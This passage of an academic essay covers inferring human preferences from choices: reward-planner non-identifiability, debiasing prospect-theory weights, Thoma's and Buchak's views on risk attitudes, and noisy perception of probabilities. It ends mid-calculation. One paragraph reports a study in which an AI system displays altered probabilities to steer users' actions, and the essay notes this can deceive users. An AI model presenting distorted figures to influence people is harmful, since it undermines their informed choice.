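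A defender of hybrid models can accept all this and reply that the assumptions are reasonable. One can adopt a standard of rational choice and use the data only to estimate the parameters within it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) answers this reply by arguing that even treating human values as a utility function is a normative commitment, and it rejects that commitment. This objection goes further than the dispute about the ticket, where both advisers accept that the woman has a utility function and disagree only about whether it covers the weighting.

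People make assumptions of this kind about each other all the time. We judge that a friend wants to be healthy but is bad at resisting cake, and others often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, because their theorem applies to human observers as much as to software. Sharing these assumptions makes them usable in practice, although they could still be mistaken.

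### Experiments and the inside of the mind

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. Suppose she mistakes 20% of failures for successes and sees every success correctly. To her, an option that works 50% of the time seems to work 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that she acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do work as often as hers seem to. An observer who sees only her actions can never tell the two apart, but might learn more by intervening.

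He can do better if the bias depends on her beliefs, so that she explains away more failures the surer she is of an option. Once she is confident enough in one option, he makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while the biased user probably keeps choosing it. The test doesn't detect a user who sees all failures correctly but overlooks some successes, because a run of failures affects her just as it affects an unbiased user. It is still unknown whether passive observation alone could identify the belief-dependent bias.

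The successful test compares two kinds of user that Biechy and colleagues specified in advance, both of whom want successes. It identifies the planner once the reward has been assumed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the observer already knows the person's policy in every state, and therefore how the person would respond to every such intervention, but the rival decompositions still fit.

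Another reply is that one should look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house, kings over tens. Only one pair of cards could give Bob a better hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

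The procedure in Alice's head might distinguish these explanations, even though her choice doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for her. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. A reader can see that the first Alice wants to win and the second wants to lose, provided the variable for her chance of winning really represents that chance.

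A follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, explains why this condition is hard to check. Suppose Alice's program contains a quantity h₂ that depends only on how confident Bob looks, and she folds when he looks confident. If she takes confidence as a sign of good cards, h₂ is an estimate of his hand, and she folds to protect her money. If she thinks he is a bluffer, the same value of h₂ means that his cards are weak, and she folds to give him the pot.

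The post argues that more structure can narrow what a component could mean. If h₂ moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, and also takes account of Alice's own hand, it is much more plausibly an estimate of who will win. In a detailed enough mind that deals successfully with the world, only a few interpretations of each part may make sense. Brain scans could provide some of this evidence for people. Evidence about internal structure improves on choices alone, because two people with the same policy can differ internally.

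Researchers might find a brain signal in the ticket buyer that matches a weight of 0.13 when she reads "5%". The signal could reflect her belief about the chance of winning or how much she likes a long shot. If it fell towards 0.05 after she had watched several hundred draws, it would look like a mistaken belief that experience had corrected. If it stayed at 0.13 while she described the odds accurately, a liking for long shots would be more plausible. But this inference assumes that beliefs respond to evidence and that likings need not, and a person with a stubborn false belief could produce the same steady signal. Her statements about the odds would not settle the matter either, since they are part of her policy and someone has to decide whether they are sincere and well informed.

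## The view that the weighting is error and the utility is the preference

Decision analysts help clients choose by measuring their utilities and calculating which option is best. They usually assume that expected utility is the right standard for decisions. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, adopt this assumption and use prospect theory to describe how people depart from the standard. On this view, the utility function is the person's preference, while probability weighting and loss aversion are errors that distort her answers to the analyst's questions.

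### Why an analyst might correct a client's answers

Suppose a patient with a chronic illness is considering a risky operation. To calculate its expected utility, an analyst needs a utility for her present state, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the probability equivalence method, he asks her what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would make a gamble as good as staying ill. If she says 90%, her present state has a utility of 0.90 under expected utility theory. In the certainty equivalence method, he fixes the chances and asks which sure outcome is as good as the gamble.

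The methods give different utilities, although they should agree if people maximise expected utility. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, 2007) reports that probability equivalence gives systematically higher utilities, and cites a study in which one health state's utility ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method.

Prospect theory offers an explanation. Suppose the patient treats her present state, with utility U, as the reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U and death a loss of U, so her indifference means that

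w⁺(p)·(1 − U) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·U

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, w⁺(0.9) is about 0.71, w⁻(0.1) is about 0.17 and λ is 2.25. Solving for U gives 0.65 instead of 0.90.

Suppose the operation succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise kills her. The uncorrected utility implies that she should decline, since 0.80 is less than 0.90, while the corrected one implies that she should accept. An analyst who used the correction would recommend a 20% risk of death to someone who said 10% was her limit.

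That sounds reckless if he can ask her again, but Bleichrodt and colleagues propose the corrected utilities only for cases where he can't. In an interactive session, he could show her that her answers conflict and let her revise them. The proposal assumes that she would accept expected utility once she saw the conflict. A good argument for accepting it is that the woman with the ticket would pay several times as much to raise her chance of $100 from 0 to 5% as to raise it from 50 to 55%, and she may struggle to say why. But Slovic and Tversky found with the Allais paradox that such arguments don't persuade everyone. It is also unclear whether reflection uncovers a preference or creates one.

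If she isn't available for questions, the analyst still needs a number. Leaving her answer uncorrected means assuming that w(p) = p and λ = 1, which most of the evidence contradicts, so an approximate correction may be better than none. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' own experiment, such a correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

Correcting for probability weighting doesn't always work so well. In *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, Bleichrodt measured utilities with one-stage gambles and with theoretically equivalent two-stage gambles. The two sets of utilities differed, and correcting for the usual weighting curve made the difference larger. Borrowing average parameters is also risky. Bleichrodt and Pinto suspected that participants in one of their health studies overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do, and a standard correction would go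 too far for such people. A hybrid model could reduce this problem by estimating the curve from the client's own choices, if there are enough of them.

### Debiasing the ticket buyer

Applied to a fitted model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit cumulative prospect theory to the person's choices.
2. Keep the basic utility function, which is the value function without λ.
3. Discard the weighting function and λ.
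4. Recommend the option with the highest expected basic utility.

For the ticket buyer, whose basic utility is linear, this leaves only the ticket's average payout of $5, so the advice is to decline the ticket at $8.

Removing the weighting leaves a person's utility function unchanged, so the corrected choices need not maximise average winnings. Someone with the median parameters of Tversky and Kahneman's students has the basic utility x^0.88, which makes him mildly averse to risk. With the weighting, the model prices the ticket at about $10 for him. Without it, the price falls to about $3.30, which is below the average payout because of that risk aversion.

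An AI system can get a similar result by changing the probability it shows instead of the advice it gives. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, started with forecasts from a neural network and calibrated them, so that events forecast at 80% would happen about 80% of the time. They then passed each probability through the inverse of the weighting function, with g = 0.71, a value from a survey of people in the United States. If a person perceives a displayed 91% as 80%, the system displays 91% when the chance is really 80%. (Their formula for the inverse is approximate. They put its average error at under one percentage point, though for 80% it gives about 94%.)

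They tested the idea with online workers in two experiments. In the first, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers, with small bonuses for approving loans that the borrower went on to repay and rejecting those that ended in default. Each person saw 20 cases and one of five kinds of forecast:

- the network's raw probabilities
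- calibrated probabilities
- calibrated probabilities with the inverse weighting
- raw probabilities with the inverse weighting
- a control in which the displayed probabilities had no connection to what happened

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's actions followed the forecasts. Calibration with inverse weighting produced the highest correlation between forecasts and actions in both experiments. Its advantage was statistically significant over every alternative except, in the loan experiment, the raw probabilities with inverse weighting. Participants did not report trusting the combination more.

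Nizri and colleagues measured whether people acted in line with the forecasts, not whether they acted in their own interest. The inverse function also pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 100%, so the result may arise because people respond more firmly to confident forecasts, whether or not they misperceive moderate ones. Nizri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system that overstated its confidence encouraged people to follow its advice.

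For the ticket buyer, whose g is 0.61, the display would have to show 0.8% instead of 5%. She would then value the ticket at $5 and turn it down at $8. If she misperceives small chances, the false number corrects her impression. But if she likes long shots, she has been deceived into turning down a ticket worth $13 to her. This second possibility is a strong reason to tell users about any such adjustment.

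### Whether the utility component measures value

Debiasing works only if the basic utility function measures how much a person values outcomes. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) tested this with 47 economics students in France, measuring their utility of money both with and without risky choices.

For the risky measurement, each student compared two gambles. One paid 5,000 francs with a chance of one third and 2,000 otherwise. The other paid a larger sum, t₁, with a chance of one third and 1,000 otherwise. The experimenters adjusted t₁ until the student found the gambles equally good. They then replaced the 5,000 with t₁, found the next sum t₂ in the same way, and continued up to t₆. Writing t₀ for the initial 5,000 francs, prospect theory implies at each step that

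w(1/3)·[U(tᵢ₊₁) − U(tᵢ)] = [1 − w(1/3)]·[U(2,000) − U(1,000)]

The right-hand side is always the same, so each step up adds an equal amount of utility, whatever the student's weighting function looks like.

The measurement without risk used direct judgments. Students named the sum s₂ whose advantage over t₁ felt as large as the advantage of t₁ over 5,000 francs, and continued this way up to s₆. If both methods measure the same thing, each s should equal the corresponding t. On average, s₆ was 30,161 francs and t₆ was 26,810. The differences were not statistically significant at any step.

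Thirty-four of the students also priced gambles in the ordinary way. On average, they considered 13,329 francs for certain as good as a two-thirds chance of t₆ with 5,000 francs otherwise. If 5,000 francs has a utility of 0 and t₆ a utility of 1, then under expected utility 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.67. But by the first method, the sum with that utility was about 18,000 francs. Earlier studies suggest that people weight a two-thirds chance at about 0.51, and correcting for this lowers the utility of 13,329 francs to 0.51. By the first method, the sum with a utility of 0.50 was about 14,200 francs, which is much closer to 13,329. After the correction, Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the measurements.

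This is the best evidence for keeping the utility function, because the direct judgments give it a meaning outside the model, but it has limits. The riskless sums were higher on average at every step, and by the last step they were an eighth higher. A sample of 47 with widely varying answers could easily miss a real difference. The payoffs were hypothetical. They were also all gains, so the experiment couldn't test loss aversion. Abdellaoui and colleagues compared group averages and assumed one weighting function for everybody in the correction. They got no significant results for individuals, whom an adviser would most want to understand. They also point out that in their first method, students indirectly report how strongly they prefer one sum to another, which makes the method's agreement with direct judgments less surprising.

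More fundamentally, the study supports the claim that the utility is the preference, but not the claim that the weighting is error. A person can value each dollar equally, say so when asked, and still care about how risk is spread over her possible winnings, so agreement between the two utility functions does not show that her weighting is a mistake.

### What the utility component may leave out

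In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2023) argues against debiasing, even assuming that expected utility is the right standard and prospect theory the right description. She starts with debiasing's main attraction. Many economists oppose overriding people's goals for their own good but accept helping people reach those goals, which Thoma calls means paternalism. But inconsistent choices usually don't reveal what the goal is. If someone picks the healthy snack when it is at eye level and the unhealthy one otherwise, either choice could be the mistake. Prospect theory appears to solve this problem by supplying a utility function that represents the person's goals, so an adviser need only correct how the person pursues them.

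Thoma doubts that the utility function captures all of a person's ends. Someone may enjoy the thrill of a gamble, dread uncertainty, or care about the probability of avoiding a loss. These are features of the whole gamble, so a utility function over sums of money cannot represent them. Economists can redescribe the outcomes, for example as "$0 after an exciting wait", but they first need to know what the person cares about. Thoma imagines two people who make exactly the same choices, and so are described by the same fitted model, though one cares only about money and the other also cares about the chance of avoiding a loss. Debiasing may help the first person, but it disregards something the second values.

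Loss aversion raises this problem in its most practical form. Suppose a woman with linear basic utility, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting is offered a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. She values the bet at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100, or −$37.50, and refuses it. An analyst who debiases her valuation by setting λ to 1 values the bet at +$25 and advises her to accept.

In a passage that Thoma quotes, Bleichrodt and colleagues correct for loss aversion only when it depends on irrelevant changes in how someone describes a decision. If losses are more serious than gains for intrinsic reasons, they count the effect as part of genuine utility. One could try to tell the two cases apart by describing the bet differently. Suppose the woman has $1,000 in her account and can either leave it there or take an even chance of ending up with $1,150 or $900. If she accepts this version but refuses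 the original, her refusal depended on the word "loss". If she refuses both because she needs $950 for rent, falling below that amount really is worse for her, and the adviser should respect her answer.

Thoma replies that the two will be difficult to separate in practice, and that ruling out values that depend on the frame restricts what people may care about. A person might mind giving up money she already regards as hers, even when she understands that the final balances are the same. Her loss aversion may also be partly preference and partly error. If, on reflection, she would count losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, the coin flip is worth zero to her. An adviser therefore needs to know how much of the 2.25 to remove, but the fitted model gives only the total.

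### Risk neutrality and the Cookie Monster

Thoma's other objection still applies if the basic utility function captures everything a person values. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has eaten. He can have 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 100 or none. He would be indifferent between the gamble and 45 cookies for certain, so he takes the 47. His cousin, the Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally, but she is indifferent at 50, so she takes the gamble. Thoma finds both choices reasonable because the cousins have the same ends and he is just more cautious in pursuing them.

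The Aficionado and the Monster can both satisfy all the axioms of expected utility, the Aficionado with a straight utility function and the Monster with a curved one. A curve of about x^0.87 would produce the Monster's indifference at 45, which happens to be close to the x^0.88 of Tversky and Kahneman's students. The curve represents what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, a reluctance to take chances that has nothing to do with how much he values the outcomes, so it doesn't mean that he values later cookies less.

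If expected utility permits pure risk aversion, debiasing is stricter than expected utility requires. It maximises the average of a measure of value, which makes the person neutral towards risks to what she values. Thoma compares this to forcing someone to take the right-hand road when the left-hand one leads to her destination equally well. The ticket buyer's weighting may break the axioms, but it doesn't follow that all of it is a mistake. If she corrected her choices herself, some of it might remain as a pure attitude to risk. Philosophers who defend weighting as rational go further and reject expected utility as the standard, which Thoma's argument doesn't require.

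Thoma prefers the expected-utility model that fits the person's choices most closely, so that the adviser changes as little as possible. Suppose a cautious man has linear basic utility and the weighting function w(p) = p². He values a 50% chance of $100 at 0.25 × 100, or $25, and would rather have $30 for certain. An adviser who debiased his choices would value the gamble at $50 and tell him to take it. But an expected-utility model with u(x) = √x also gives the gamble a value of $25, and it matches his price for every gamble that pays a single prize or nothing. An adviser following Thoma would therefore tell him to take the $30. The advice would differ from his choices only for more complicated gambles, where no expected-utility model can match those choices exactly.

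The ticket buyer is harder to accommodate, because she likes long shots and is wary of likely prizes. The last column below uses the power function that best fits her own prices for these five gambles, about x^0.81.

| Chance of $100 | Her own price | Debiased | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13 | $5 | $2 |
| 25% | $29 | $25 | $18 |
| 50% | $42 | $50 | $42 |
| 75% | $57 | $75 | $70 |
| 95% | $79 | $95 | $94 |

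The closest-fitting model matches her price for the even chance. It correctly implies that she would take $45 over that gamble, whereas the debiasing adviser would tell her to gamble. But its price for the ticket is even further from hers than the adviser's is. She would buy the ticket at $4, and the adviser would recommend buying it, but the model implies that she would decline. Overall, the model is only slightly closer to her prices, with a root-mean-square gap of about $11 compared with $12 for debiasing. A more flexible curve could match these five prices, but not the prices of tickets with larger and smaller prizes as well.

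The result also depends on which gambles the adviser includes. If he fits only the 5% ticket, the best power function is x^1.48, and the advice at $8 changes to "buy". Thoma's proposal therefore needs a rule for choosing the gambles and deciding how much each one counts. She prefers it because it overrides people no more than necessary, but that reason applies to the whole set of choices, not to each one.

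### What defenders can answer

A defender of debiasing can say that the closest fit keeps the distortions he wants to remove. The patient's answer of 90% fits an expected-utility model perfectly, with a utility of 0.90 for her present state. If a certainty equivalence question would have given 0.65, minimising the distance from her answers averages two measurements, at least one of which is wrong. He can also accept the charge of risk neutrality and defend it. Thoma notes that the legal scholar Matthew Adler makes neutrality towards risks to one's own wellbeing an explicit extra assumption, which he calls "Bernoulli", because the axioms of expected utility don't imply it. Anyone who accepts that assumption has a reason to debias, but the defender needs to argue for it separately, and many people will share Thoma's judgment that the Cookie Monster has done nothing wrong.

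The defender's position is stronger when there is nobody to defer to. Health authorities choose treatments for whole classes of patients, one of the uses that Bleichrodt and colleagues had in mind, and they have to turn conflicting survey answers into a single utility. In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, the economist Robert Sugden (2022) stresses that the 2001 method was a way of handling inconsistent survey responses, whereas economists now use it to help people avoid supposed mistakes in their private choices. He denies that "true preference" and "bias" have an empirical basis in either case. Even for someone who accepts both ideas, the two uses differ, because the health authority has to choose a number, while an adviser who isn't sure that the ticket buyer's weighting is an error can tell her that the ticket returns $5 on average and let her decide.

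## The view that weighting is a way of valuing risk

Debiasing takes expected utility as the standard of good choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects that standard in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a paper drawn largely from her 2013 book. If she is right, the woman with the ticket may weight probabilities without making a mistake.

### A third ingredient of choice

In expected utility theory, a person's preferences depend on how much she wants each outcome and how likely she thinks each action is to bring it about. Buchak adds a third judgment, about how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. Two people, like Thoma's Cookie Monster and his cousin, can want the same things equally and agree about the chances, yet differ in how cautiously they pursue what they want. Buchak holds that both can be rational. She also counts maximising expected utility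 as rational but, as Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, denies that everyone has to do it.

Her formula builds up the value of a gamble from the bottom. Order the outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ). The person is sure of at least u(x₁), and each step up adds some utility, multiplied by the weighted chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + w(chance of x₂ or better)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(chance of xₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

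REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, and Buchak calls w the risk function. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, applies the formula to someone who could leave a dull, secure job with a utility of 4 for a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of ending in a life with a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. With w(p) = p², the calculation runs:

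| Step | Chance of getting at least this far | Added value with w(p) = p | Added value with w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 80% | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| 2 more | 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 1 more | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 4.01 | 3.10 |

The start-up has slightly higher expected utility than her job, but the person with w(p) = p² keeps the job. A bolder person with w(p) = √p would value the start-up at 4.88.

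Buchak's arithmetic is the same as in Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, except that she applies w to the person's own degrees of belief and Quiggin applied it to stated probabilities. According to Buchak, Quiggin's weights represent optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that differ from the known probabilities, so they are mistakes about the odds. Her own w describes how the person pursues the things she wants, and is neither a belief nor a desire.

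Buchak's view complicates the division of behaviour into a planner and a reward function. On her view, w belongs to the planner because it concerns how a person gets from their ends to an action, but it is not a bias, and someone helping that person should respect it. Sorting a model's components into planner and reward therefore doesn't separate error from preference.

The philosophers H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley (2015) place risk attitudes among a person's values, arguing that people can value chances themselves. Expected utility theory assumes that once someone knows whether she won, it makes no difference to her what her chance had been. They deny that rationality requires this. The ticket buyer might be glad to have had a shot at $100 even after losing, in which case the chance itself was part of what she paid $8 for. On Buchak's view, the chance need not be worth anything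 to her in itself. The purchase isn't a mistake on either view merely because she weights probabilities.

### The Allais choices

Buchak's main example is the pair of problems that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. One can set them out as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to be drawn:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
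| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Between A and B, they will probably win nothing either way, so they choose A for its larger prize. They choose D over C because D guarantees a million.

No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, the two problems are identical. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them, so a person who prefers A should also prefer C.

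With w(p) = p² the choices fit together. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. Then:

- A is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.020, and B is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.012.
- C is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.990, and D is worth 1.

The result holds whenever $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as $1 million. Someone who valued money linearly would choose C despite her caution, so the result also depends on the utility function.

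Thoma and Weisberg (2019) dispute even this success in *No escape from Allais*. They argue that Buchak's theory applies only when the outcomes include everything the person cares about, and that it then has trouble accounting for the usual Allais choices. A million dollars isn't a final outcome, since the winner might fall ill or invest it badly. Option D is therefore a gamble too, and loses some of the certainty that made it attractive. Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both of Buchak's replies.

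Buchak also has an argument that doesn't depend on Allais. Expected utility theory can explain caution only by a curved utility function, and the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation works badly for small bets. Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, however rich she is. If she maximises expected utility and her utility curve never bends upwards, she must also refuse a coin flip that loses $1,000 or wins any sum at all, and hardly anyone is that cautious. A person with linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = p² would refuse the first bet but accept a coin flip that loses $1,000 or wins $10,000.

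### Whether a shared outcome should matter

The argument for independence is that only one ticket will be drawn. If it is ticket 50, A and B pay the same, so ticket 50 gives no reason to prefer either. If it is one of the first eleven, what ticket 50 would have paid is irrelevant.

Buchak replies that the other tickets determine where an outcome ranks, and that a person may care about this. Her example uses coin flips. Suppose someone gives two thirds of the weight to the worse side of the coin and one third to the better, and values money linearly. She is indifferent between these two gambles:

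- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- $0 on heads and $170 on tails

Suppose someone gives the worse side of a coin toss twice the weight of the better side. If heads is the worse side, an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails. If heads is the better side, it doesn't. She values a bet that pays $110 on heads and $50 on tails at $70, and one that pays $100 on heads and $70 on tails at $80. Her valuation of each dollar hasn't changed. Buchak compares this to redistribution, where someone could favour taking $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but oppose taking $20 from the worst-off to give $10 to the best-off.

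This reply shows that a person who violates independence can have a coherent reason for doing so. It won't persuade anyone who thinks ranks shouldn't matter, and at this point neither side has an argument from premises the other accepts.

A defender of expected utility can also try to accommodate the Allais choices by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing under C might be worse than winning nothing under A, because the person knows they turned down a certain million. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, answers that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like and assign them any utilities, the theory permits almost any choices. She credits the philosopher Richard Pettigrew with a redescription that avoids this problem. But in one of her examples, it assigns a utility of 2.4 to the best outcome of a gamble and 5.1 to the worst, although the person would rather have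 the best outcome for certain, so it is hard to see these utilities as measuring what the person wants.

### Choices made in sequence

The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that people who follow Buchak's theory can do worse by their own standards when they choose in stages. For example, in the Allais lottery with the utilities above, a woman with w(p) = p² prefers D, the certain million, to C. Before she chooses, someone offers her $10 to hear whether the drawn ticket is among the first eleven.

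If it isn't, C and D both pay a million. If it is, D still pays a million and C gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which she now values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She would therefore switch to C. She foresees this, so she turns down the $10 in order to take D without the information. Yet if she had accepted the $10 and then chosen D anyway, she would have been $10 better off whichever ticket came up. Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would prefer C both before and after getting the information, and so would take the $10.

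Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better in every case. She offers two responses. The woman can resolve to take D and stick to it, which gets her the million and the $10. If she can't bind her later self, the better plan was never available to her. She is then like two people who each act sensibly but end up with a result that neither likes best. Buchak concedes that her theory can't be combined with both this second way of choosing and the claim that rational standards apply to a person's whole series of choices.

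Sticking to the plan seems the better answer for ordinary people, who make and keep resolutions. But it requires the woman to take the million at a moment when she prefers the gamble. An adviser who wants to respect her attitude to risk would have to decide which moment's preference to follow, and a fitted w doesn't include that information.

### Repeated gambles

People face many gambles in life, and over many gambles, average winnings tend to come close to their expected value. A person who always maximises expected value will therefore almost certainly end up richer than one who doesn't. If the ticket buyer pays $8 for each of 100 tickets in separate draws, she spends $800 to win $500 on average, and has only about a 6% chance of making a profit.

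A defender of Buchak can reply that the theory doesn't recommend buying all 100 tickets. If the buyer applies the same weighting function, with g = 0.61, to the total winnings, the 100 tickets together are worth about $470 to her, or $4.70 each. She would pay $13 for one ticket but refuse the whole set at $800. Risk mostly cancels out over a long series, so her attitude to risk makes little difference there. A patient who considers a dangerous operation once in her life has no series to rely on, so the argument gives her no reason to change her attitude.

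The reply implies that if the woman buys a ticket every week and considers each one separately, she will eventually pay $800 for tickets that she values at $470 as a whole. Buchak's theory gives her a reason to regret the habit, even if it permits any single purchase, and a defender may not welcome that consequence.

### Whether the experimental curve is a permissible one

It is one thing to show that some weighting is rational, and another to show that the curve found in experiments is the rational kind. Buchak's usual example, w(p) = p², gives more weight to worse outcomes throughout. The experimental curve is an inverse S, steep at both ends and flat in the middle. For five equally likely outcomes, the decision weights are:

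| Outcome | w(p) = p | w(p) = p² | g = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20% | 4% | 26% |
| Second | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Fourth | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Worst | 20% | 36% | 39% |

The Allais choices fit both of the last two columns, since they require only that a rise from 10 to 11% count for less than a rise from 99 to 100%. But the woman with g = 0.61 values the ticket at $13, while someone with w(p) = p² and linear utility values it at 25 cents, so a defence of caution doesn't justify buying it.

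Buchak's formal conditions permit the inverse S. They require that w run from 0 to 1 and never fall as the chance rises, and perhaps that it be continuous. A review of *Risk and Rationality* notes that risk functions can bend one way in one part and the other way in another. But Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be coherent, but she gives the worst case too much importance. Buchak draws no exact line between the two, so the theory alone doesn't show whether paying $13 for the ticket is reasonable.

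One defence is that people care about both the worst and the best outcomes. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lola Lopes had people choose between lotteries with similar average payouts but differently spread prizes. *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (Rablen, 2023) describes her account, in which some people consistently attend to the worst outcomes, which she called security, and others to the best, which she called potential. Lopes also described "cautiously hopeful" people, who attend to both. The ticket buyer could be one of them, wanting protection from disaster and an occasional chance at something wonderful.

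Rablen derives the inverse S differently. Each person in his model is either an optimist or a pessimist, with a function π(p) that overweights or underweights the better outcomes throughout. She also compares what she gets with everything else the gamble might have paid, and minds falling short more than she enjoys doing better. A parameter λ measures this asymmetry, and the resulting weighting function is

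w(p) = π(p) − λ·[1 − π(p)]·π(p)

An optimist with π(p) = p^0.6 and λ = 0.8 would, from optimism alone, give a 5% chance a weight of 0.17 and a 95% chance a weight of 0.97. The second term lowers these weights to 0.055 and 0.946, producing a mild inverse S. Rablen proves that, within his model, only an optimist who is also averse to such losses can have a curve of this shape.

Rablen presents this as a preference interpretation, but two of its parts sound more like error. He describes an optimist as someone who tends to believe that a gamble will turn out well, and such a belief is false if the odds are known. His proof also relies on the assumption that people either hugely overweight very small chances or almost ignore them, which he justifies by pointing to their difficulty in perceiving small probabilities correctly. The paper contains no new data, although Rablen suggests testing whether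 people with inverse-S curves are optimistic and loss averse.

Peterson and colleagues found that the weighting curve shifts with the other gamble on offer. A defender also has to explain this shift, because a settled policy for trading security against potential should not change with the alternative. Weighting in general is therefore easier to defend than the particular curve that most hybrid models recover.

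### Advice for the ticket buyer

Buchak proposes that when we choose on someone else's behalf, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice is safer but does less good. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but under Buchak's rule we should give him ice unless we know that he would take the risk.

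Under the rule, an adviser who accepts the fitted curve as the woman's attitude to risk should buy her the ticket at $8, and at any price up to $13. An adviser choosing for a stranger should decline, since under any cautious attitude the ticket is worth less than its $5 average payout if money has linear utility. Buchak leaves open whether an adviser should defer to an unreasonable attitude, and whether he needs to know the person's attitude to risk in general or to the particular choice. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) treats deference as one of three possible positions, along with using any permissible attitude and using one required attitude for everybody.

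The fitted weight could also reflect the buyer's mistaken belief about the odds, so the adviser should first check that she understands them and ask how often she buys a ticket. If she understands the odds and wants only one ticket, Buchak's view gives him no reason to talk her out of buying it, unless he can show that her attitude to risk is unreasonable.

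## The view that weighting comes from noisy perception of numbers

If an adviser asks the woman with the ticket for her odds, she may correctly answer "5%" and still base her decision on a vaguer impression of how large 5% is. Some economists and psychologists think the weighting function describes this vagueness. On their view, her fitted weight of 0.13 is her best estimate of a quantity she senses only roughly, rather than a taste for long shots or faulty reasoning.

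The idea comes from research on perception. When people see a cloud of dots too briefly to count them, they tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, describe this as a sensible response to noisy perception. The brain registers the number with random error, so an unusually high reading is probably too high. A person who knows roughly how many dots to expect makes smaller errors on average if she moves her estimate towards that number. As this explanation implies, the point where overestimates turn into underestimates depends on the range of numbers in the experiment.

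Khaw and colleagues argue that someone can read a printed 5% correctly and still have an imprecise sense of its size, because the brain represents a number in several ways. People use an exact form for arithmetic or for repeating the number, and an approximate sense of its size for quick comparisons. The exact form is enough to choose $22 over $20. Deciding whether a 5% chance of $100 is worth $8 takes either a calculation or a judgment of size, and they suppose that people often rely on the judgment. If so, the woman's accurate report of the odds doesn't show that she likes long shots.

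### From a noisy signal to a weighting curve

Khaw and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities by assuming that the mind represents the log-odds of a chance, z(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches both ends, so that the step from 1 to 2% is as large as the step from 50 to 67%. The model has two parts:

- A chance p produces a signal r, which equals z(p) plus a random error with variance ν².
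- Before seeing the signal, the person expects log-odds near z(p₀), where p₀ is a typical probability. The variance of her expectations is σ².

If both follow a bell curve, her best estimate of the log-odds is a weighted average of the signal and the typical value. The errors in the signal cancel out over many occasions, which leaves

perceived log-odds = k·z(p) + (1 − k)·z(p₀), with k = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

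A precise signal gives a k near 1, and a useless one gives a k near 0. Take k = 0.6 and a typical probability of 37%. For the ticket, the calculation runs:

- The log-odds of 5% are −2.94, and those of 37% are −0.53.
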